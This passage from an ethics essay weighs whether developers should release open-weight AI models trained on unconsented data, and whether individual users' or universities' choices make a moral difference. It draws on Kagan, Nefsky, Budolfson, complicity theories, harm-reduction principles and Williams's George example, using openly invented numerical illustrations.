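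Brooks's claim in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" no longer holds for hacking. Waiting for strong evidence is also risky because copies of the weights may spread before it arrives. Most importantly, Brooks is arguing about what governments should forbid. A developer that is legally free to publish still has to decide whether it should, and it can reasonably hold back on weaker evidence than would justify a law.

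*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release, in which developers open a model further as they show that doing so is safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. Only verified researchers could download the weights of a few of the most capable models, much as UK Biobank restricts its medical data. Others could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

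Both restrictions have drawbacks. Verified researchers can leak the weights, and Meta's limits on who could get the first Llama model failed to contain it in 2023. A sandbox is safer and still allows research, but researchers lose privacy and independence because the developer can watch them, change the terms or shut it down. People who want open weights to escape that control would benefit least from tiered release.

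Tse and colleagues turn the idea into three zones. A developer publishes a green model in full, restricts or delays a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one. The developer has to judge a model by what it could do after others modify it, so an open model reaches the yellow zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one would. The developer still makes the decision. Three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, and the framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice.

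Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights while selected security partners tested it. It published them on 28 August, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai said that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws by the time it published the weights, and each flaw that programmers repaired before then left attackers with one fewer to use. But two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software, and a delay does not make the model any safer after release. A month later, Fasano and colleagues reported how easily its safeguards failed. Z.ai could no longer take the model back, and its page on Hugging Face has since shown 410,000 downloads in one month.

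### "Someone else will release it"

Krikorian argues that a closed lab can cut off access only for its own customers, while companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral publish strong models anyway. A developer could conclude that withholding its weights would prevent almost no harm. This is partly right, but by the same reasoning, releasing them would add almost no benefit.

Let *B* be the benefit of a release, *M* the harm from misuse, *R* the harm from encouraging developers to take data, and *p* the chance that someone else soon releases an equivalent model. If someone else does, the world gets the benefit and the misuse either way, and the developer's own release adds neither. So the release makes a difference of *B* − *M* only with probability 1 − *p*. The developer collects its customers and praise whatever its rivals do, so *R* counts in full:

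Net value = (1 − *p*)(*B* − *M*) − *R*

Suppose *B* is 10, *M* is 4 and *R* is 2. If *p* is 0.5, the net value is 0.5 × 6 − 2, or +1, and the developer should publish. If *p* is 0.8, it is 0.2 × 6 − 2, or −0.8, and the developer should not. The net value becomes negative when *p* passes two-thirds. A higher chance that someone else will publish makes the release look worse here, because it shrinks the good the release would do along with the harm but does not reduce the encouragement to take data.

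A high *p* cannot make a harmful release beneficial either. If *M* were 12, the net value would be −4 with no rival expected and still −2.4 at *p* = 0.8. Similarly, a developer 80 per cent sure that a rival will soon publish an equally dangerous model would still be responsible, in expectation, for 20,000 of the 100,000 deaths a year in Greenblatt's estimate. This calculation leaves aside the moral question of whether anyone may do a wrong because somebody else would.

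*B* includes new benefits, such as convenience, as well as avoided harms, such as repaired security flaws. Someone following a strict harm-reduction rule would count only the avoided harms. If that halves *B* to 5, the net value at *p* = 0.5 falls from +1 to −1.5, so they would oppose a release that a consequentialist would support.

Recent releases suggest that *p* is often high. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared on 16 June 2026. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July, and CAISI found that it outperformed GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws. When a rival arrives six weeks later, the earlier release adds only about six weeks of benefit and misuse. But *p* could fall if governments intervene. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports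 that analysts warn China may soon change its rules on open models.

Other models can also replace some of a model's abilities but not others. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on a programming test, close to Kimi K3 at 88.3 and a new DeepSeek model at 87.9. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4, compared with 32.2 for Kimi K3. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, programmers would have lost little, but attackers would have lost the best open model for exploiting flaws. In the invented example, if rivals are 80 per cent likely to match the useful abilities but only 20 per cent likely to match the dangerous ones, the release adds 2 units of benefit and 3.2 of misuse, so it does net harm even before counting *R*.

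The encouragement to take data would shrink too if a rival's release would provide some of it anyway. A developer's new customers and recruits are its own, but a free model trained on unconsented data also helps persuade investors and legislators that such training is normal, and a rival's model would do the same. The table shows the net value when a rival's release would supply none, half or all of *R*:

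| | None of *R* | Half of *R* | All of *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | +1 | +1.5 | +2 |
| *p* = 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |

*R* would also be smaller for a developer that had begun paying for licences, since its success would no longer depend on taking data. If a developer trained only on material used with permission, *R* would be close to zero, and the release in the example would be worth +1.2 even at *p* = 0.8. *R* might be negative if a good model of this kind persuaded other developers to ask permission first. Such a model would probably have a smaller *B*, as Comma and Apertus do, but few other developers are likely to release an equivalent, so a larger share of that benefit would be due to the release.

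## Whether one user's or institution's choice makes a difference

A developer who publishes a model's weights changes what other people can do, but one user's choice seems to change nothing. OpenAI would run its business in the same way with one fewer of ChatGPT's 900 million or so weekly users, and Z.ai would hardly have behaved differently with one fewer of GLM-5.3's 410,000 monthly downloads. If only outcomes matter, people apparently have no moral reason to cancel a subscription, or to download or avoid an open-weight model.

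In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), the philosopher Julia Nefsky describes many choices, from driving to buying meat, where enough people acting together would prevent or reduce a harm, yet no single act seems to affect it. She points out that if the harm will be the same either way, it is hard to see how anyone has a reason to act, let alone a duty.

### A small chance of a large effect

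Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), replies that a small chance of a large effect can matter as much as a small effect that is certain. In Kagan's example, a butcher sells factory-farmed chickens and orders them in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each time sales reach a multiple of 25, the butcher orders another crate and the farm raises 25 more birds. For a shopper who doesn't know the day's total, there is a 1 in 25 chance that it will be an exact multiple of 25, in which case not buying would have spared 25 birds. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore one more chicken raised on a farm.

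An AI lab might respond to its customers in a similar way. Suppose that for every 100,000 customers who leave in a year over its use of unconsented data, a lab licenses 10,000 books that it would otherwise have taken. If 167,000 people leave, none of them makes a difference, because the lab would have licensed 10,000 books without any one of them. But if exactly 100,000 leave, each of them makes a difference. A customer who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the lab to license 10,000 books, so the expected effect of leaving is a tenth of a book. That is also the average effect, 10,000 books divided by 100,000 people. Larger batches would not change the result. If the lab licensed 100,000 books for every million departures, the chance would be ten times smaller and the effect ten times larger.

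The calculation depends on the shopper not knowing how many other people will buy chickens. Kagan imagines a caller who proves to a shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. The shopper then knows that a 67th purchase will not trigger an order, so its expected harm is zero.

Some effects don't seem to come in batches. To an investor, 410,001 downloads seem no different from 410,000. Kagan argues that there must still be a tipping point. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to notice. If someone asks the victim after every switch whether it hurts, the answer is "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so it must change at some switch. Likewise, an investor who would reject a developer with ten downloads and fund one with a million must change their mind at some number in between. Nefsky, in *Consumer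 Choice and Collective Impact* (2018), doubts that every case has such a sharp point, but accepts that most food purchases do.

### When companies can absorb the loss

Mark Budolfson argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) that buyers usually know more than Kagan assumes. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales ever passed 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer might expect a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, which averages out to one extra shirt per purchase. That fraction is right only if every sales total is equally likely. Since sales have never come close to 18,000, the chance that one purchase will trigger the larger print run is almost zero.

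The same knowledge changes the lab example. Suppose customers have a forecast of how many others will leave this year, whose errors follow a bell curve and are within 10,000 about two-thirds of the time.

| What the customer knows | Chance that leaving tips the decision | Expected number of books licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the likely total | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| About 60,000 others will leave | 1 in 75 million | 0.00013 |
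| About 95,000 others will leave | 1 in 28,000 | 0.35 |

If the forecast is 60,000, the lab has a buffer of 40,000 customers, and one departure has about 1/750 of the average effect. If the forecast is 95,000, one departure has three and a half times the average effect. So Budolfson's point doesn't always reduce the effect of a choice, but it means that nobody can calculate the effect from the batch size alone.

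He thinks real buffers are usually reliable, even when they are small. Shops and wholesalers throw some meat away at every stage, and this slack absorbs small changes in sales. Producers may also pay little attention to demand. Many American ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, whatever the price of beef. Nefsky asked an executive at a large agricultural company whether the gluten-free fashion had reduced its wheat production. The executive said no, because a 5 per cent loss "doesn't really matter to them". QuitGPT's signers equalled about 0.28 per cent of ChatGPT's users. AI labs also make some of their largest decisions years ahead, and a few thousand cancellations will not undo Anthropic's long-term contracts for computing power.

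Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, in *Counting Your Chickens* (2022), use market data to defend a version of Kagan's conclusion. One estimate suggests that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise only about 760,000 more, because higher prices would put off some other buyers. Each purchase therefore adds 0.76 of a chicken on average, so if some purchases have almost no effect, others must have more than the average. An employee who knows a shop's ordering policy might have reason to think that buying a chicken there has unusually little effect. Most shoppers don't know the policy, so they should expect their own purchase to have roughly the average effect.

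This is a good reply about chickens, but it relies on evidence that large changes in demand affect production. Nobody has a comparable figure for how cancellations affect a lab's treatment of authors. Lost revenue explains neither OpenAI's promise to amend its Pentagon contract nor Anthropic's payment for pirated books. Budolfson notes in the description of a later talk that, in newer models, some individual votes and purchases are effective and others are almost useless, depending on the setting. Evidence about chickens therefore can't settle the question for AI.

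Cancelling a ChatGPT subscription has a much more certain effect on OpenAI's revenue than on its behaviour. Budolfson argues that buffers protect a farm's revenue as well as its production, because the shopper pays a shop and not the farm. ChatGPT subscribers pay OpenAI directly, so each cancellation costs it up to 240 dollars a year. If the aim is simply to give OpenAI less money, one person can achieve a little of it alone.

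### Small groups and famous people

Acting as a group doesn't automatically solve the problem. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, argues that a buffer strong enough to remove an individual's reason to act tends to remove the group's reason too. In the example with a forecast of 60,000 departures, there is about a 1 in 32,000 chance that departures will reach 100,000 anyway. If 10,000 boycotters leave together, the chance rises to 1 in 740 and the group's expected gain is about 13 books. If 50,000 leave together, the chance is 84 per cent and the expected gain is about 8,400 books. If the only purpose is to change this decision, the smaller boycott is nearly as futile for the group as for each member.

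People can also make a difference by influencing others. Nefsky imagines thousands of fans buying fair-trade coffee because Beyoncé does. If influence were the only good reason to buy it, most of the fans would have no reason to copy her, and Beyoncé would in effect be fooling them into a pointless purchase. This is a little too harsh, since thousands of fans may together pass a tipping point that none could reach alone. But Nefsky is right that people who influence nobody can't justify their choice by a famous person's influence. A reader who quietly installs the same program as Doctorow influences nobody, even if Doctorow influences his readers.

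### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is to reject the assumption that an act can help only if it makes a difference. Many voters think their vote does something towards their candidate's victory, though they don't expect to decide the election. Nefsky thinks they are right. Asker, in *The problem of collective impact* (2023), sets out the theory as two conditions that must hold when the person acts:

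1. The outcome might fail to occur, at least partly because too few people act in this way.
2. The outcome might occur, at least partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates this with passengers scooping water out of a sinking ship. If pumps that cannot fail will start in time, the passengers' work is unnecessary, even if they save the ship before the pumps start. If there are no pumps and the ship could still either sink or stay afloat, each bucketful can help, although the ship might have survived without it.

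By this test, someone who cancels ChatGPT can help change OpenAI's conduct if the outcome is still undecided and the number of customers could affect it. Under the same conditions, someone who runs a local model can help weaken closed labs. But downloading that model may also help its developer train another one on data used without consent.

Nefsky thinks the resulting duty is imperfect, Kant's term for a duty that leaves people some choice about when to fulfil it. Someone worried about the climate ought to forgo enough drives and flights over the years, but no particular drive need be wrong. An equivalent duty about AI would allow someone who usually avoids ChatGPT to ask it an occasional question. That is less strict than general refusal, and it fits the way many people already behave.

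James Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, disputes that helping in Nefsky's sense gives anyone a reason to act. Asker argues that the theory fails Nefsky's own standards because it doesn't provide a reason strong enough to outweigh minor convenience in all the cases it should cover. The theory is also hard to use for harm reduction, because a local-model user may be helping to bring about both a good outcome and a bad one, and its two conditions don't determine how much they are helping with either.

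### Complicity

Other philosophers ask whether a person takes part in a wrong, even if the result would be the same without them. Corey Katz's *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (2023) builds on Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's theory of complicity. Under this theory, a person is responsible for complicity if they voluntarily do something that contributes causally to another's wrongdoing, and they know, or should know, that the other is doing wrong and that their act contributes. Lepora and Goodin measure how bad the complicity is by multiplying the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution.

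Katz applies this to Carla, who goes to a huge retailer and buys a dress made by enslaved children. The retailer would stop selling the dresses if it had fewer than 10,000 buyers, but it has a million, so Carla's purchase changes nothing. Katz argues that the purchase still contributes. If ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, and ten rocks would have been enough to kill him, no single rock was necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that none of the throwers had any part in his death. Lepora and Goodin's explanation is that each throw could easily have been decisive if most of the others had missed.

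Carla's contribution is tiny, so how wrong the purchase is depends on how much she would have to give up to avoid it. If a fairly made dress is just as nice and costs the same, Katz thinks she should buy that one. If it costs three times as much and Carla is a parent on a low income, buying the cheap dress for her daughter's first day at school may be acceptable. Katz is less sure about the case where Carla can afford the fairly made dress but would rather spend the money on something else.

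Someone who pays for Claude or ChatGPT meets Lepora and Goodin's conditions if taking the data was wrong and the company is still doing it. They pay voluntarily, the lawsuits are public, and the money helps to fund the next model. Someone who runs a local model also acts voluntarily and can learn about the data, but their causal contribution is doubtful. They can't have contributed to the original training, which was finished before they downloaded the model. They might contribute to the next round by adding to the download count, but the developer, its investors and its rivals would have to make decisions first. Lepora and Goodin hold that each such step makes a contribution smaller.

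Katz contrasts Carla with someone who takes a discarded dress from the bin behind the shop. That person probably contributes nothing to the retailer's wrongdoing and so isn't complicit. Someone who copies a model from a friend's disk is in a similar position. The comparison is weaker for an official download, because Meta released Llama partly so that outsiders would adopt and improve it, whereas shops don't throw dresses away to attract users.

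That difference matters more for Tristram McPherson, who thinks people are complicit when they knowingly fill a role that a wrongful plan requires. Meta's plan required users, so downloading Llama fills a role even without payment. If the plan also includes taking more books, a home user could be complicit in that. Home users are less likely to be complicit under Christopher Kutz's theory, which holds that people share responsibility for what a group does when they share its goal and act to advance it. The crews who bombed Dresden did so, even if the raid would have been just as destructive without any one of them. Katz doubts that Carla shares the retailer's goal, because she only wants a dress. Doctorow wants to find typos, which doesn't make him a partner in any developer's data collection.

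Katz adds that knowingly buying the dress may show disrespect for the children who made it. Nefsky replies to arguments of this sort with the example of Ben, who cares about animals but orders chicken at a restaurant because he correctly believes that his order won't harm any. Nefsky argues that the order doesn't express indifference to animals unless Ben is ignoring some other reason not to eat chicken. A person who runs a local model in the honest belief that it harms no author is like Ben. People who refuse to run one out of respect would answer that there is another reason, since some authors have said they don't want their books used in this way.

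### De Fine Licht on universities

In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (2025), Karl de Fine Licht asks whether one university has a strong moral reason to ban or heavily restrict students' use of generative AI. He examines exploitative labour, environmental damage and threats to privacy and learning, and says the same reasoning applies to data scraping.

De Fine Licht argues that developers build general models for everyone and would keep building them whatever a single university decided. Even if a small risk of causing harm counts morally, he considers the university's effect on climate change practically zero. If a university restricted AI and students used it less, data centres might use less water, but students might just use it secretly. Under a restriction, students with little money would be left with the tools that protect their privacy least. A university could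 influence others by its example, though he thinks this is more plausible for MIT or Harvard than for a less famous one.

He then considers the objection that a university should not take part in wrongdoing even if it makes no difference. He replies that the wrongs lie in particular companies' practices, not in AI itself, so a university can choose better suppliers and press for improvements. Tools that others build on open models such as Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek are "further removed from the original wrongdoing", which some theories of complicity treat as less serious. Restrictions could also put students at a disadvantage, leaving the university with strong moral reasons on both sides. Finally, he argues that the same standard, applied consistently, would require a university to ban computers, because mining their materials also involves exploitation and environmental damage. Without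 computers, the university could barely teach or do research.

Using a model through an intermediary is a weak defence against objections to how its training data were obtained. A university's teaching assistant built on Llama still runs on weights that Meta trained with pirated books. The intermediary may reduce the university's contribution to Meta's next model, but it doesn't answer the objection to using a model trained this way.

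The comparison with computers refutes the claim that a university must give up everything whose production involves serious wrongdoing, but not the weaker claim that taking part in a wrong is a reason against a purchase, which better reasons can outweigh. A university cannot work without computers and may find no supplier that avoids the harmful mining. But it taught students without chatbots until late 2022, and for some tasks it can now use models such as Comma and Apertus, whose developers took more care over permission to use training data. It can therefore buy laptops and restrict ChatGPT without contradicting itself, just as Carla may be right to buy the cheap dress if she is poor but not if she is rich.

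De Fine Licht's outline of the restrictive argument mentions only a "strong pro tanto reason", meaning one that counts in favour of a policy but can be outweighed. The case of computers therefore shows only that other reasons sometimes outweigh it. Doctorow's examples of transistors and rockets have the same limitation. They show that nobody can avoid every tainted technology, which is no reason to accept all of them. But de Fine Licht is right to demand consistency. A university that restricts AI because of how companies make it should be able to explain why that reason is decisive for AI but not for its computers.

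### Institutions acting together

De Fine Licht is more hopeful about universities that coordinate. Labs want them as customers, hire their graduates and care what students think. Many labs have published ethical policies, which universities can hold them to. He concludes that universities plausibly have a duty to work against exploitation, perhaps a stricter one than most other customers have. He recommends licensed tools with good privacy protection over bans, along with teaching students to use AI responsibly and pressing companies for fair labour and less environmental harm. He admits that many universities would currently fall short of this.

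One university's signature on a joint demand may change nothing, just as one user's choice may. But there are far fewer universities than individual users, and a university can explain its choice. As Katz observes, a large retailer cannot tell whether a dress went unsold because a customer was morally outraged or for some ordinary reason. A university negotiating a contract can write that it will buy only from a developer that honours opt-outs or publishes its data sources, so a lab that loses the sale will know why.

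An institution also moves many users at once. In the invented example with a forecast of 60,000 departures, a university that withdrew 40,000 accounts would have about an even chance of making the lab license the books. OpenAI is far larger than that lab. Fifty universities of this size would have two million users between them, which is about 0.2 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly total and fewer than the number who signed on to QuitGPT. Those numbers alone would not be enough, so the universities would have to rely on contracts, reputation and a precise demand.

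Universities could also design an agreement in which every signature is necessary. Suppose 50 of them promise to buy only from developers that honour opt-outs, and the promise takes effect only when all 50 have signed. No university then gives up a useful tool for a campaign that never starts. But one reluctant university could block the whole agreement, so a lower threshold might work better. Such a pact would be much harder for individual users to organise, since nobody could easily check whether 50,000 strangers had kept their word.

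### The same doubt about open models

Supporters of open-weight models sometimes argue that one person's refusal to use AI makes no difference. Doctorow says that rejecting a technology because of its makers achieves nothing. But one person running a local model doesn't lead OpenAI to cut its prices or Alibaba to publish its next set of weights either. A company that can ignore one lost customer can also ignore one new user of a rival model. The same difficulty applies to critics who say that each download rewards the taking of data.

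Suppose a download has a 1 in 10 million chance of leading a developer to release another model, and that the release would do 10 units of good by weakening closed labs and 4 units of harm by encouraging developers to take data. The download's expected good is then one millionth of a unit, and its expected harm is four-tenths of a millionth. The same chance applies to both, so neither a supporter nor a critic can count one effect in full and dismiss the other as negligible. If the chance were 1 in 100, both figures would be much larger, but the good would still be two and a half times the harm.

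One user's chance of affecting a developer's plans may differ between developers. A non-profit deciding whether to keep maintaining a small model might notice ten new institutional users, while Meta would probably not notice ten thousand extra downloads. A hospital that adopts Apertus is therefore more likely to affect the developer's plans than one that adopts Llama. Cancelling a paid plan takes money from a closed lab whether or not the customer then installs a local model, so the lab's loss is a reason to cancel but not a reason to install the model.

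For someone working alone at home, the expected effects on other people may be so small that the convenience of using a model outweighs them. That reasoning would justify Doctorow's typo checker, but also a ChatGPT subscription.

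## What harm reduction can and cannot decide

A university buying software for 40,000 people cannot dismiss the effects of its choice as negligible, and neither can a developer about to publish a model's weights. Either could choose the option with the lowest expected harm, but that rule comes from drug policy, where the people at risk are mostly the ones who accept the help.

### Who bears the harm

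A person who injects drugs bears most of the risk from a dirty needle and decides whether to take a clean one. The National Harm Reduction Coalition's *Principles of Harm Reduction* calls for help to be offered without coercion and for people who use drugs to have "a real voice" in designing it. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?* adds that they should help run and evaluate the services.

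Users and developers make the choice to use open-weight models, but authors and artists bear much of the harm. Nobody asked the authors whether they would rather see their books in a free model than in a closed one. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to a local model for the authors' sake may reduce the harm to them, but they never agreed to bear any of it.

In *The Ethics of Harm Reduction*, Kleinig (2008) distinguishes harm to the person taking the risk, harm to other people, and costs to society. He thinks a policy can go wrong by concentrating on one and neglecting the others. A 2002 Australian report defended needle programmes because they saved the state the cost of treating AIDS and hepatitis C. Kleinig supported the programmes but found the argument disturbing because it was about taxpayers' money and hardly considered the drug users. He also thought it affected funding, because the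 state paid to prevent expensive diseases but not to meet the users' other needs. A case for open-weight models that counts customers' savings and OpenAI's lost revenue, but not what happens to authors, has the same fault.

The dispute over female genital cutting shows why consent matters. Some doctors cut girls themselves because they expect traditional practitioners to do it more dangerously, and they call this harm reduction. *Medicalization of female genital cutting in Malaysia* replies that harm reduction usually involves reversible measures and people who can give informed consent. A child cannot consent, and nobody can undo the cutting. Training a model on a novel is nothing like injuring a child, but when a developer publishes the model's weights, the novelist has not consented either, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

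A consequentialist can answer that harm matters whoever bears it. Kleinig's examples of harm reduction include breath tests for drivers and smoking bans in public buildings, which protect bystanders. If switching to open-weight models left authors better off, the improvement would still count even though no one had consulted them. This reply is good enough to save the rule. But users of open-weight models still cannot claim the moral credit that needle exchanges earn by serving people who come to them for help.

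Developers could get closer to the original idea of harm reduction by asking authors what they want. Matuschak (2023), in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, promised to give the public a say before deploying any AI system of his own, and to withdraw the system if the public objected. A developer who publishes weights could consult the public first, but could not withdraw the weights once others had downloaded them.

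Harm reduction could also be applied to AI by following King, who sees drug programmes as compassion for the badly off. He thinks such programmes would probably do poorly if officials compared them with other uses of the same money. Putting the badly off first would mean giving more weight to an illustrator who is losing her livelihood than to a programmer who saves 20 dollars a month. It would also mean giving extra weight to a student who cannot afford a subscription, so it does not automatically favour refusing free models.

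### The baseline and the list of options

Suppose a university scores four options for the harm they would do by concentrating power and by encouraging developers to take data. The scores are invented, and lower scores mean less harm. The consented-data model scores slightly worse on concentration than the open-weight model because it is less capable, so more staff would keep using a closed service for difficult work.

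| | Concentration | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed subscription | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Open-weight model, unconsented data | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Consented-data model | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No generative AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The open-weight model reduces harm by 6 compared with the subscription and adds 8 compared with going without AI. The options rank the same either way, so people who disagree only about whether the open-weight model "reduces harm" can settle it by saying what they are comparing it with.

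Leaving an option off the list is more serious, because it can change which option is chosen. The university will choose the open-weight model if it compares it only with the subscription, but will choose the consented-data model if that is also on the list. The consented-data model belongs there only if the task is modest, because models of this kind aren't good enough for harder ones.

Turner (2025) proposes in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives* that it is wrong to continue a harmful practice when a less harmful alternative is affordable, accessible and does the same job. Under this test, surgery without anaesthetic became wrong only when ether and chloroform became available in the 1840s. The test applies only if both the harm and the reduction in harm are significant. The worse the harm, the less closely the alternative has to match the practice it replaces.

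By this test, Doctorow should switch to a model such as the smaller Apertus if his current one does significant harm, because Apertus can also find typos. If the harm is trivial, he doesn't have to. A software company has a better excuse for using a stronger model, unless the harm is severe enough to justify using a much worse one.

Turner admits that people will disagree about what counts as the same job. A vegetarian burger can have as much protein as a beef burger without tasting the same, and which of these matters depends on what someone thinks a burger is for. Institutions face the same problem when they write specifications. A university that asks for a tutor that can explain first-year statistics may find a consented-data model that is good enough. If it asks for a model that matches the best closed one on every test, it rules out consented-data models before comparing any harms.

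Going without AI is often missing from the list too. Drug workers can reasonably leave out abstinence because they cannot make other people quit. An IT department may likewise predict that students will use chatbots regardless of the rules, and offer them a private one. But someone who says "I'm going to use AI anyway" is describing their own decision, so they can't treat it as an outside limit on what they can do.

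If abstinence is an option, it wins easily unless benefits also count. Suppose the subscription is worth 12 to the university, the open-weight model 10 and the consented-data model 6. After subtracting the harms, the results are −2, +2 and +1, compared with 0 for abstinence. The open-weight model comes first, although two other options do less harm. People who defend the open-weight model as harm reduction often rely on such benefits, and their case would be clearer if they said so.

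### Adding up unlike harms

The totals in the table treat one point of concentration as equal to one point of data harm, and there is no particular reason to do that. Let *w* be the number of times more that a point of concentration counts. The open-weight model's total harm is then 3*w* + 5, and the consented-data model's is 4*w* + 1. The open-weight model does less harm only if

3*w* + 5 < 4*w* + 1, which means *w* > 4.

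So anyone who prefers the open-weight model given these scores must think that concentration counts more than four times as much. Someone who fears that a few companies will control most skilled work might accept that weighting, but an illustrator whose pictures developers have taken probably would not.

The threshold is also very sensitive to how much open weights weaken closed labs, which is one of the least certain facts in the whole dispute. The other scores are the same as before:

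| Open-weight model's concentration score | It does less harm only if *w* is |
|---|---|
| 2 | more than 2 |
| 3 | more than 4 |
| 3.5 | more than 8 |
| 4 | no value is high enough |

In the last row, the open-weight model weakens closed labs no more than the consented-data model does, so it has no benefit to offset the greater harm to authors. A blogger who only checks for typos is in this position, because cancelling ChatGPT costs OpenAI the same amount whichever local model replaces it. The weighting matters only when an open-weight model can replace a closed one and a consented-data model can't.

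Facts alone cannot determine *w*. Kleinig points out that people disagree about which harms exist as well as how bad they are. When Texas tried in 2007 to require schoolgirls to be vaccinated against a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, supporters counted the cancers it would prevent, while opponents counted the loss of parents' authority and the message they thought it gave about sex. King adds that defenders of harm reduction tend to conceal these judgments in their calculations.

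Adding up harms and benefits also ignores how they are distributed. Weakening closed labs might help millions of people slightly, while using data without consent might cost a few thousand illustrators much of their income. In a simple total, the many small gains could outweigh the illustrators' losses. A consequentialist can give extra weight to severe losses, but that is another moral judgement, and it would change the scores.

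Still, everyone who chooses between these options has to weigh the harms somehow. Bowman refuses to, and his theory gives no guidance when every option does some harm. A consequentialist can at least say which weights would change the answer, and often people don't need to agree on the weights. The subscription in the example is worse than the open-weight model on both power and consent, so it loses at every value of *w*, and people can agree to reject it even if they disagree completely about which matters more.

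### Less bad and permissible

The option that does less harm may still be wrong. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) describes a would-be murderer who can kill brutally, kill gently or not kill. If he isn't going to refrain, he ought to kill gently. It doesn't follow that he may kill gently, because he ought not to kill at all. Advice to use an open-weight model "if you're going to use AI anyway" has the same form. It can be good advice for someone who won't give up AI, but it doesn't show that using the model is acceptable.

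Joe Horton's all-or-nothing problem, published in 2017, shows that an act can do good and still be wrong. Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, lose your arms to save one of them, or lose your arms to save both. Because the sacrifice is so large, most people would say you may do nothing. But if you do sacrifice your arms, saving only one child seems wrong, since you could save both with the same sacrifice.

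Suppose you dislike one of the children and are not going to save both. If doing nothing is permissible and saving one child is wrong, it seems you ought to save neither. That is a terrible conclusion, because a child who could have lived will die.

Horton answers that your willingness to lose your arms removes your excuse. If you are willing to save one child, you ought to save both, and if you won't save both, you ought to save one. Pummer objects that nobody would then ever go beyond their duty by making a sacrifice, because anyone who makes one was willing to, and so was required to. The answer is also oddly lenient towards misers, because someone who was never willing to help does no wrong by holding back, while someone who was willing does.

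Pummer's own solution is a conditional permission. You ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one. Pummer supports this with a harsher case in which you can drop into red-hot coals to save a hundred children, or save them and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Saving only the hundred would be wrong, but it would be absurd to tell someone who was going to do so that they must let the hundred die instead.

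Suppose a programmer is considering spending a year of weekends improving a free model, though she has no duty to do so. For the same effort, she could work on a model built from data used without consent or on one whose developer had permission. Both projects would do some good overall, but the one with permission would do much more. By Horton's reasoning, choosing the other project is wrong even though it is better than doing nothing, so "It's better than nothing" is an incomplete defence. But her critics shouldn't tell her to do nothing either. Pummer would allow her to work on the worse project if she isn't going to work on the better one.

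The programmer's case differs from saving one child, which takes nothing from anyone, because work on her model may reward the taking of data. Pummer discusses a case where you can lose your arms to save a child's left arm, or lose them to save that arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm may be so disrespectful to the child left to die that it is worse than doing nothing, and you would then lose your permission to do it. People who think that training on data without consent seriously wrongs authors could argue that the programmer loses her permission in the same way.

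A strict consequentialist avoids the puzzle by denying that you may do nothing. You must save both children, and saving one is the next best thing. On this view, though, the programmer may have to give up her weekends, along with much else. Other consequentialists only rank acts as better or worse, without saying which are permissible. Harm reduction works well as a ranking of this kind, but people can't use it to decide whether they may stop at second best.

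### George the chemist

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, tells of George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to someone likely to pursue the research with more zeal.

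A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams disputes that this is obviously right. He thinks utilitarians ignore a common belief, that people answer for their own acts in a way they don't answer for anyone else's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) warns against reading this as a simple counterexample, because Williams was objecting to how utilitarians reach their answers. He suspected that their answer was right in another of his cases, in which a traveller can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. His objection is that they ask George to treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a sum that other people's plans have largely determined. Someone who always did this would no longer be acting on any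 convictions of their own.

A researcher who objects to training models on books without consent is in much the same position if a closed lab offers her a job. Somebody else will take the job if she refuses, and if she joins, she might persuade her colleagues to license more books. Harm reduction therefore gives her a reason to join. Williams would say that she still has to ask whether this is work she can do, and that the fact that someone else would do it doesn't settle the question.

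A developer who publishes a model because rivals will publish one anyway has a weaker case than George. George would slow the research by taking the place of somebody keener, whereas releasing the same kind of model as rivals slows nothing down. By the earlier formula for net value, the release also adds little good if a rival would soon have supplied the same benefits. The developer also chose the training data itself, so it isn't simply filling a vacancy, as George would be.

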